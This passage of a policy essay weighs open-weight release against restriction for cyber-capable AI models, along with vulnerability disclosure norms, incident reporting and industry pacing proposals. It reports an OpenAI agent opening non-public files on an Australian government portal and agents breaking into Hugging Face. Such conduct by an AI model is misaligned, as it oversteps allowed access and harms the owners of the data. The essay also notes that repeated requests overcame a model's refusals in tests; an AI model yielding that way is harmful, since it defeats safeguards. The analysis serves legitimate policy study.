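The lag also depends on which abilities are measured. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes tests by the company Vals of models attacking two simulated networks. A restricted OpenAI model reached about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model reached 73% at a fraction of the cost. In the harder scenario, where the model had to go through one company's network to reach another's, OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's reached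 21.

The gap was wider still when Hacktron gave five models a working attack on PHP and asked them to adapt it to a realistic website. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3 had not broken into the remote site after more than 20 hours, and the other two open-weight models failed at the first step. This was a single task set by a company that sells security services, so it is weak evidence of the average gap, but official tests also found a gap. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint test by CAISI and AISI, but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at writing exploits.

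A model can therefore be an adequate substitute when the task is finding flaws but not when it is attacking a difficult target. A developer that uses one average lag for all cyber abilities may withhold some for too long and release others too early.

### The case for open weights

The case for open weights is strongest when skilled adversaries already have a substitute, because withholding the model then keeps it from defenders without stopping those adversaries. In Commey's model, publishing is better in this situation if the help to defenders and the other benefits outweigh the extra opportunistic misuse and the permanent losses.

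The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how restrictions can hinder defenders. To reconstruct the attack, the company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards kept them from processing real attack commands. It finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept sensitive data inside the company. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more.

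Commey's argument depends on how much protection many scattered users produce, which he calls defensive network productivity. Safeguarded open weights win 26.8% of the combinations when this productivity is in the lowest quarter of its range, and 60.4% when it is in the highest. Scattered users may know old or local software that no central team would look at. But they add protection only if they use the model for defence and finish the work, and nobody has measured how often they do.

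The Hugging Face example is also weaker evidence for publication than it first appears. The company needed a model that would process its data and run on its own machines. Without publishing anything, a developer could give vetted responders a private copy or a special mode with fewer refusals, as Commey suggests. Neither would help a small organisation that never gets through the vetting, so open weights have the clearest advantage for defenders whom no selection process would reach.

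Open weights also have benefits unrelated to attacks. They help researchers and other developers, and they can spread power beyond a few companies, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Weights alone do not guarantee all of these benefits, since some research also needs the training data. The size of the benefits strongly affects the comparison. When Commey raises the benefits that the other policies have over controlled access from the lowest to the highest quarter of the range, the share won by controlled access falls from 31.5% to 6.5%.

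### The case for restriction

Restriction makes most sense if publication would create many new attackers who could not find a substitute for the model. Safeguards on published weights would discourage some of them. Commey's starting values assume that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make legitimate defensive work 13% less effective. But AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, and repeating the request overcame the refusals.

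Attackers may also adapt faster than defenders. Papadatos, quoted by The Next Web, says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He thinks nobody should publish the weights of models with dangerous abilities. His argument depends on μ and on the number of opportunistic attackers. If hospitals could install patches within days, publication would be much less dangerous.

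The evidence from October 2026 is mixed. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), a post in the newsletter Interconnects AI, describes a wave of critical software flaws as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but the disclosures do not show that open models caused the damage. Hacktron notes that a researcher found the PHP flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol through one of OpenAI's restricted programmes, then worked with PHP's maintainers on a fix. By 26 October there had been many attempted attacks, but there was no convincing public evidence of successful attacks on a large scale.

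Hacktron suggests two explanations. Criminals may find it hard to make money from a break-in and fear prison, or the open-weight models available to them may not yet be good enough to adapt the attack to each target. If the first explanation is the main one, publishing a stronger model might not change much. If the second is, restricting stronger models is currently preventing attacks, but only until open-weight models improve. Tests of open-weight models can show when they become good enough, but not how many criminals would then use them.

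Some evidence suggests that restricted access helps defenders. A paper mentioned by Mediafax found that the number of flaws disclosed by large US firms in Project Glasswing rose by about 120% relative to Chinese technology firms that could not join. The increase was only about 40% relative to other large firms outside China. Even 40% may overstate the protection gained, because Anthropic chose the participants and the paper counts disclosures rather than repairs.

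The other main argument for restriction is that the developer can still release the model later, whereas nobody can recall published weights. Waiting is therefore worth more than a simple comparison of expected harm and benefit suggests, provided that the developer learns something useful in the meantime. It could measure how quickly defenders install patches, how often safeguards block legitimate work, and whether small attackers are using existing open-weight models. Commey's model leaves out such learning. A developer that withholds a model without collecting this evidence still delays defenders' access to it, and will be no better informed when it next has to decide.

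## How much should be published about a dangerous capability?

A developer that withholds a model still has to decide what to tell people about it. It can announce that the model has a dangerous ability, publish what the model found or produced, and report incidents in which the model did something it shouldn't have. In April 2026 Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, but gave details only of flaws that already had a fix.

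Announcing that a model has a dangerous capability can help anyone who needs to prepare. The details of a software flaw mostly help people who can repair it or want to exploit it. An incident report matters most to the victim. A developer may therefore have good reason to announce a capability at once, withhold the details of flaws for months and report an incident within days.

### Information hazards

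In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of the types he describes matter here. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary who learns which ones worry experts can skip much of the search.

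A working attack on a web browser is a data hazard. Announcing that a model can write such attacks is both an idea hazard and an attention hazard. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to try it and succeed. This may have happened with GPT-2, which more than five groups replicated within six months, though some of them might have built such a model anyway.

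Rival laboratories probably learned little from the announcement of Mythos Preview, because they were already training their models to write software and the hacking ability came with that. Criminals may have learned more, because the announcement showed that using a model to search software for vulnerabilities was worth the effort, and they could try it with weaker models that were already public.

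Saying nothing about a dangerous capability also has risks. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often backfire, because an adversary who notices the secrecy may conclude that the secret is valuable. Mythos Preview leaked before Anthropic announced it, so silence would not have kept it secret for long. If Anthropic had said nothing, hospitals and software maintainers would also have had no reason to prepare, and the public would have had no way to judge the company's decision.

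Bostrom catalogues the harms but does not weigh them against the benefits of openness. Announcing a cyber capability usually seems to do more good than harm, since it gives attackers little they can use directly and gives defenders a reason to act. The case for an announcement is weaker when few people could act on the warning. If a model could help beginners make a particular biological weapon, publicly naming the weapon would draw attention to it, and most readers could not protect themselves. The developer could give the specifics to governments and vaccine makers and tell everyone else only that the model had crossed its threshold.

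### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers have long had to decide when to publish the details of a flaw. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, they tell the software's maker privately and publish after a repair or a fixed time. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps to coordinate such reports, divides the process into six phases:

1. **Discovery:** a researcher finds the flaw.
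2. **Reporting:** the researcher tells the maker, or a coordinator if necessary.
3. **Validation and prioritisation:** an analyst checks that the report is accurate and decides how urgent it is.
4. **Remediation:** the maker develops and tests a repair, usually a software patch.
5. **Public awareness:** the public learns about the flaw and the repair.
6. **Deployment:** users install the repair.

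Deploying the patch comes last, so attackers can learn about a flaw while many systems still have it. They may not need a written description. Google's Project Zero team (2019), which looks for flaws in widely used software, considers a public patch to open-source code roughly equivalent to publishing the flaw, because attackers can study what the patch changes.

Software makers usually get 90 days to repair a flaw before researchers publish it. For over a decade before Project Zero, its researchers had let makers set the timetable. Many repairs took more than six months, and some makers never repaired the flaw. Project Zero then began publishing after 90 days whether or not a repair existed, and later added a grace period of 14 days for makers who were nearly finished. Of 1,927 flaws it counted between February 2015 and July 2025, makers repaired 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within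 the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60, about 3%, without a repair.

Project Zero argues that publishing those 60 did not help attackers much. An attack on modern software usually has to combine several flaws, and a Project Zero report typically describes only one. Anyone skilled enough to complete the attack could probably have found another flaw. That argument was about human attackers, and AI models weaken it. If an open-weight model can turn public Firefox fixes into working attacks, completing an attack from a published report no longer takes much skill.

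### The best delay

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) analyses how long to wait before publishing a software flaw. In its model, a planner acting for society sets the deadline for publication, and the software's maker decides when to release a patch. A quick patch costs more to develop, while a slow one leaves users exposed for longer. The maker typically takes longer than is best for society because it bears only some of its users' losses. A deadline can make it hurry, since those losses grow once attackers can read about the flaw.

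A simple example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a patch that takes *t* days costs $3.6 million divided by *t* to develop, and users lose $1,000 for every day without it. The total cost to society is

*3,600,000 / t + 1,000t*

The total cost is lowest at 60 days. If the maker bears only a quarter of users' losses, it counts $250 a day instead of $1,000 and takes 120 days, which raises the total cost to $150,000.

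Now suppose that publishing the flaw doubles users' losses to $2,000 a day. The maker's share after publication is then $500 a day, which gives it a reason to hurry, up to a point. Even if the researcher published immediately, the maker would take about 85 days to fix the flaw.

| Deadline | Patch arrives | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | $150,000 |
| 85 days | Day 85 | $127,000 |
| 60 days | Day 85 | $152,000 |

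The best disclosure deadline is the earliest one the maker will meet. With a 60-day deadline, attackers can read about the flaw for 25 days before the patch arrives, and society is slightly worse off than with no deadline.

Arora, Telang and Xu also found that giving a maker longer does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the affected feature, the planner can set a shorter deadline. But such workarounds sometimes raise the total cost, because they leave the users who cannot use them worse off.

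### When a model finds flaws faster than people can repair them

AI developers that search for flaws in other people's software have adopted their own versions of these rules. The table compares Project Zero's rules with Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (last updated in March 2026) and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

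| | Project Zero | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline without a repair | 90 days | 90 days | None |
| Extension | 14 days if a repair is about to arrive | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress | Not needed |
| Attackers already use the flaw | 7 days | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish; no set time |
| Full details after a repair | 30 days later | Usually 45 days later | Usually when the maker agrees |

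Anthropic also promises to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them, which has proved difficult. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 repairs. The share repaired had doubled since May, from about 6% to 12%, but the number still unrepaired had tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,500.

Many of those flaws were well past the 90-day deadline. Anthropic had reported 1,596 of them by 22 May. Even if all 629 repairs were for flaws in that group, at least 967 had no known repair more than five months later. Some of the reports were probably mistaken, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an independent check. Maintainers may also have decided that some real flaws were not worth repairing. But hundreds of real flaws past the deadline would be a new problem, since Project Zero published only 60 unrepaired flaws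 in ten years.

The worked example shows why a deadline is less useful here. Suppose a flood of reports means each patch takes four times as much effort to finish by a given date. The maker would then need about 170 days even under pressure, so a 90-day deadline would expose the flaw 80 days before the patch. A deadline can speed up a company that is able to hurry but would rather not, but it does little for volunteers who already have more reports than they can read. Publishing their unrepaired flaws would mainly harm their users.

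Dropping the deadline is not a good answer either. OpenAI's policy lets it publish without permission if a maker doesn't respond or act diligently, but the maker cannot know when that will happen. Project Zero abandoned a similar arrangement because repairs took too long. It also found that attackers regularly discover the same flaws as researchers. That should happen more often as capable models spread, because similar models given the same program may well find the same flaws. By the end of the year, an open-weight model might be able to find a flaw that Mythos Preview found in April.

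Another weakness is that the deadline countdown starts only when the maintainer receives a report. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the flaws that Anthropic's models had found, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports through those firms. Anthropic says limited capacity is delaying reports of many confirmed flaws. Sending reports at a manageable pace is considerate to maintainers, but a flaw waiting to be reported has no deadline, and nobody who could fix it knows about it.

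It is also unclear how strictly Anthropic applies its own deadline. VulnCheck, a security company, found that nearly three weeks after launching its public dashboard, Anthropic had left ten flaws undisclosed for more than 90 days. VulnCheck also called the policy contradictory, because Anthropic promises details after 90 days or a patch, whichever comes first, but elsewhere says it will generally wait 45 days after the patch. The two passages are compatible if Anthropic plans to publish a short notice first and the full technical details later, but it should state this in the policy.

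A developer can reveal that a flaw exists without describing it. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero publicly says which software has a flaw within about a week of reporting it, so companies that build products on that software know to expect a patch. Project Zero thinks this gives attackers nothing useful, since all complex software has flaws. But an attacker with a capable model may benefit from knowing which program to search. Anthropic's public list reveals less about each unpublished flaw, showing only its digital fingerprint and, once the maintainer has the report, its severity, so users cannot tell which software to watch.

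Sharing among defenders is easier to justify. According to Tech Brew, the partners in Project Glasswing originally asked for confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic later loosened them so important findings could spread. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for this because most of them had no access to the findings. With more sharing, maintainers will face more 90-day deadlines. Anthropic could help them meet these by sending a tested patch with each report. In its policy, it already promises to send a candidate patch when it has one.

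### The H5N1 papers

Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011 about two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison each altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads in humans. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Fouchier submitted his paper to Science, and Kawaoka sent his to Nature.

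US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish. The board could only give advice (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011 it recommended unanimously that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board did not think the benefits for science and public health justified the risk of misuse. Butler and Ledford (2012) reported in *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board also feared the details would prompt more laboratories to work on such viruses, making an accidental release more likely. The board still wanted people with a legitimate need to have access to the full papers.

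In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization and called for full publication. The two groups revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March.

This time the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and withholding them could damage the international cooperation that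 pandemic preparation depends on. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus appeared to have both properties. They also doubted that knowing the mutations would help soon, since the virus might evolve differently in nature and existing surveillance could not detect a new strain before it spread.

The reversal also had a practical reason. Board member Ken Berns says in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work". No good international system existed for sending the missing details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. Nature published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

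The most useful lesson for AI developers is that someone has to build a channel for sharing sensitive details before it is needed. Software already has one, because most programs have a maintainer who can receive a private report. There is no equivalent for dangerous biological results. A developer whose model designs a worrying pathogen would have to choose, much as the board did in 2012, between telling everyone and withholding the information from people who could use it to protect the public.

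The board also had to decide very late. It said that researchers should identify such problems early, before a paper is ready to publish. By December 2011 Fouchier had already announced his result at a conference, so the board could remove the data hazard but not the attention hazard. An AI developer can avoid this by deciding before a test who will see the results if they are alarming.

The two sides in the 12–6 vote disagreed about how dangerous Fouchier's virus was, so better measurement would likely have helped. It probably would not have produced agreement, because the members also disagreed about how soon health officials could use the findings, which could not be determined by experiments on ferrets.

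### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

A government that finds a software flaw can also keep it secret and use it to spy on or attack others. The United States decides whether to disclose or keep such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency submits a newly discovered flaw to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for electronic spying. The secretariat notifies the other agencies, and those with an interest have five business days to say whether they agree with the proposal to disclose or keep the flaw. If they can't agree, the case goes to a board with members from ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the CIA.

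The board considers how many people use the software, how much damage an attack could do, and how likely others are to find the flaw. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, and considers the effects on US companies and allies. If the government keeps a flaw secret, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

The best-known case began before the White House published these rules. The NSA kept a flaw in Windows secret and built an attack on it called EternalBlue, then lost control of the attack. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the attack in April. In May, criminals or state hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment, to machines without the patch. British hospitals had to turn patients away. The NSA's secrecy had protected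 Windows users only while nobody else had the attack, and two months was not enough time for many of them to install the patch.

The process has features that AI release decisions mostly lack. Agencies that want to disclose a flaw argue with agencies that want to keep it secret, using criteria written in advance, and the board must reconsider each decision to withhold. At an AI company, the chief executive usually makes the final decision, and nobody is required to represent the people who would be harmed.

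However, outsiders can't easily check the process. An official report on 2023 gave the number of flaws disclosed (39) but not the number kept secret. This makes the process a poor model for AI oversight, which already has the same problem because the US framework for testing models is unpublished. The government also has an interest in keeping useful flaws secret, just as a laboratory has an interest in selling a useful model.

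The process could not handle the number of flaws that a model like Mythos Preview could find. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon has used the model to find and patch flaws across the US government. Such a search could also reveal thousands of flaws in software used worldwide, too many for ten agencies to debate one by one. They would need a default, and the safer one would be to tell the software's maker about a flaw unless an agency makes a specific case for secrecy, because rival models may soon find the same flaws.

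### Reporting incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model carrying out a task on its own, opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

So one to three months passed before OpenAI knew, and another 10 to 40 days before the Australian government did. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, while the length of the second was largely up to OpenAI.

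Developers have reasons to wait before publishing an account of an incident. Early accounts are often wrong, and a description of how the agent got in could help someone else do the same before the weakness is fixed. But these reasons don't apply to a private message to the owner of the files, who can fix the weakness, find out what else the agent reached, and warn anyone whose information was exposed. The developer can send a short notice and say in it what it doesn't yet know.

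The 90-day rule is a bad guide here because it is meant for flaws that nobody has used yet. The seven-day limit that Project Zero and Anthropic set for flaws already under attack is a better comparison. By that standard, OpenAI was late even if it learned of the incident on the last day of August. European data-protection law is stricter still, and an organisation generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator after it becomes aware of a personal data breach.

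AI laws may not cover a case like this. California requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, but its definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. It probably doesn't cover an agent reading files it should not have seen.

Once the owner has fixed the problem, the developer should also publish a general account of what happened. Incidents are some of the only direct evidence of how models behave outside tests, and other developers can use them to check their own systems. But a company that reports voluntarily gets bad publicity, while its competitors learn from the incident without any. It also looks worse than a company that never checked its agents' activity. A reporting rule that covers only known incidents would therefore reward poor monitoring, unless it also required developers to look for incidents.

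## Can one laboratory's restraint hold while others release?

A laboratory that withholds a model gives up revenue, and a rival can undo much of the safety benefit by releasing a similar model. The least cautious laboratory able to build such a model may therefore determine how long its dangerous capabilities stay out of general use.

### The unilateralist's curse

This problem would exist even if every laboratory cared only about the common good. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. If each member acts whenever she thinks the action would do good, the action happens more often than it should, because one member who overestimates the benefit is enough to make it happen.

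Suppose five laboratories have similar models, and releasing any of them would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one releases is

*1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41*

The group goes wrong 41% of the time, even though each laboratory is right 90% of the time. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, the winner's curse. The highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value, and so may pay too much.

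Unlike the laboratories in this example, real ones use similar tests and read the same research, so they will often make the same mistakes. If they always erred together, the chance of a wrong release would stay at 10%. But real laboratories earn money from releases, which probably makes each of them more likely to err. If each erred independently 20% of the time, the chance that at least one would wrongly release the model would be 67%. The curse is most serious for open weights, because nobody can recall them.

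Bostrom and his co-authors published this argument in 2016 in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Their principle discourages people from acting alone in such cases. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* lists three ways to do this: the group can decide together, members can talk before anyone acts, or they can adopt a norm of deferring to one another.

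If the five laboratories in the example voted and followed the majority, the chance of a wrong release would fall to about 0.9%, because at least three of them would have to err at once. Discussion could help too, because one laboratory may have noticed a danger that the others missed. A laboratory that follows a norm of deference would treat the other four's decisions to withhold similar models as evidence that its own estimate is too optimistic.

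A laboratory can also allow for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, argues that people who know they are fallible avoid much of the problem. To bring the group's risk back to 10%, each of the five laboratories would have to cut its error rate to about 2%. A company that wants to release its model will find that hard to do by willpower alone.

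*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without society's consent has usually been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle. GPT-2 fits this argument, since OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse even after the Brown University researchers had published their copy. But people could recover from most past mistakes, so those mistakes provide little evidence about a release that might cause a catastrophe.

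The curse works in reverse when any one actor can block a release. Suppose a release would do more good than harm, but five agencies must all approve it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one of them blocks the release is then 41%. Requiring unanimous approval therefore replaces mistaken releases with mistaken vetoes, while a majority vote guards against both.

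An agreement among laboratories to withhold dangerous models has the same weakness. It can fail if even one capable laboratory refuses to join, because that laboratory can still release a model on its own.

### Exceptions for competitors' releases

Google DeepMind and Anthropic can take rivals' models into account when they assess risk. OpenAI's framework explicitly allows it to lower its required safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

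These exceptions follow from marginal risk, since strict safeguards barely slow attackers who already have an unprotected substitute. But they also make the unilateralist's curse worse. One laboratory's mistaken release gives the others a reason to relax their safeguards, so a single error can weaken safeguards across the industry.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far it can lower its safeguards. Two companies that both made this promise could not keep undercutting each other. But a third company that had not made it could still lower the standard for both, because they would only have to be more protective than the third company, however poor its safeguards were.

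### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Its new policy does not require it to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would set the pace of development while the one that paused would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Honesty is another argument for the change. If Anthropic would not have stopped while its rivals continued, the old pledge gave the public false reassurance.

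The main argument against the change is that a pledge matters most when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. A promise to pause only with a large lead applies when the company has little to lose by pausing. Every other laboratory can justify the same condition, and if they all adopt it, none will pause unless it is well ahead. Dropping the pledge also removed a commitment that other companies might have matched, and left Anthropic to judge the size of its own lead.

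Anthropic's argument is strongest if nobody else would follow its example, and weaker if a visible pause could persuade rivals or governments to act. The company withheld Mythos Preview only two months after the change, so it had not given up restraint. But it was ahead of its competitors on that model's most dangerous ability, so the decision doesn't show what it would do if it were behind.

### Proposals for common limits

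In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that individual restraint was not enough. He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not call for a halt to training.

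Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators, such as METR staff, the kind of ongoing access an employee has, so the evaluators can check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, the plan for companies includes a waiver from competition law, which might otherwise treat an agreement to slow down as illegal collusion.

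On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies could use perplexity to measure a common limit. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next token in unseen text, and lower scores are better. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a recent model that produced major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

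OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain score until they have reached a specific milestone in monitoring their models, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. He did not say what the first limit would be. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he also did not say who would verify the milestone.

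The measure has serious weaknesses, several of which Pachocki lists himself. Companies test on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements made after the first stage of training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI built them almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Perplexity could give early warning that a model needs closer testing, but it can't replace tests of dangerous abilities.

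On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI both published further proposals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for developers of the strongest models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would let regulators block releases that posed an unacceptable risk, and would bar developers from using a much more capable model to help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a post in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, asked developers to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds.

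| Proposal | What the company has already done or promised | What it only proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 12 September | Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators. | Common standards and limits on pace, first among democracies and then worldwide |
| Pachocki, 22 November | OpenAI published its perplexity scores. | A first limit on development, tied to better monitoring |
| Amodei, 30 November | Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps with research on AI capabilities, and has delayed training its next model. | A law with a wait of 60 to 90 days and power to block releases |
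| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | OpenAI made no new specific commitment. | Limits that all leading developers would accept |

None of these proposals yet stops a company from releasing a particular model. Anthropic describes its November measures as experiments, so it could end them without breaking a promise.

### Objections and obstacles to an agreement

Several competitors welcomed Amodei's September essay. Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators too, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need a common slowdown, citing Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. That delay shows that one company can be careful on its own, but it doesn't show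 that competitors will do the same.

President Trump rejected the idea outright. The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and said "Whoever wins AI, wins". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

Trump's remark matters because the value of winning affects whether any agreement can last. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, called Trust, both players would rather pause but each fears that the other will carry on. A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a laboratory values the possible results as follows:

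| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Laboratory goes ahead | 3 | 2 |

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and going ahead is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above two-thirds. A laboratory that thinks its rival is only 60% likely to hold back will therefore go ahead, even though both would prefer a joint pause. Embedded evaluators could help by giving each laboratory good reason to believe the other will hold back.

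Now suppose that going ahead alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner gains more. Going ahead is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*. A laboratory would do better to go ahead even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. Both laboratories would need to face penalties, or have a greater fear of what could go wrong, before holding back became worthwhile.

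They would also need a way to check that everyone was complying. The New Indian Express compares Amodei's plan with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. A general release is much easier to see, which makes Musk's more modest suggestion attractive. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he doubted that research would slow but thought companies could keep new abilities from the public. Such an agreement would not address the dangers of models that companies use internally.

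### Whether rivals follow a careful leader

Amodei's case for Anthropic's strategy depends on a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push others to copy it. His main example is hiring. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He thinks the effect is strongest when Anthropic leads, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

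Other companies' actions after April 2026 give this claim some support. OpenAI, like Anthropic, gave vetted defenders special access to its cyber tools, and in September it withheld Astra's most advanced cyber functions from most users. But OpenAI might have restricted Astra without Anthropic's example. It had already treated a model as High for cyber in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and its August pauses followed the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results.

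The embedded evaluators are better evidence, because Altman made the same promise within days and publicly linked it to Amodei's essay. Keeping the promise has been harder. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi writes that the laboratories are letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. OpenAI has also influenced Amodei. It published its perplexity scores even though this gave competitors an advantage, and Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common standard.

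Restraint still put the companies that practised it at a competitive disadvantage. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, and it later cited this disadvantage as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Google meanwhile launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post critical of Anthropic. Google evidently did not join a general slowdown, though the launches alone don't show that it was careless.

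Developers of open-weight models have followed Anthropic's example least. Through 2026, Z.ai and the makers of Kimi and DeepSeek kept publishing the weights of models that were only months behind the best closed ones. The pressures that Amodei describes probably affect these developers less, since they mostly recruit from a different pool and gain customers by offering what the American laboratories withhold. Anthropic's restraint may well have encouraged OpenAI to be more careful, but a dangerous ability still becomes public once any capable developer publishes it.

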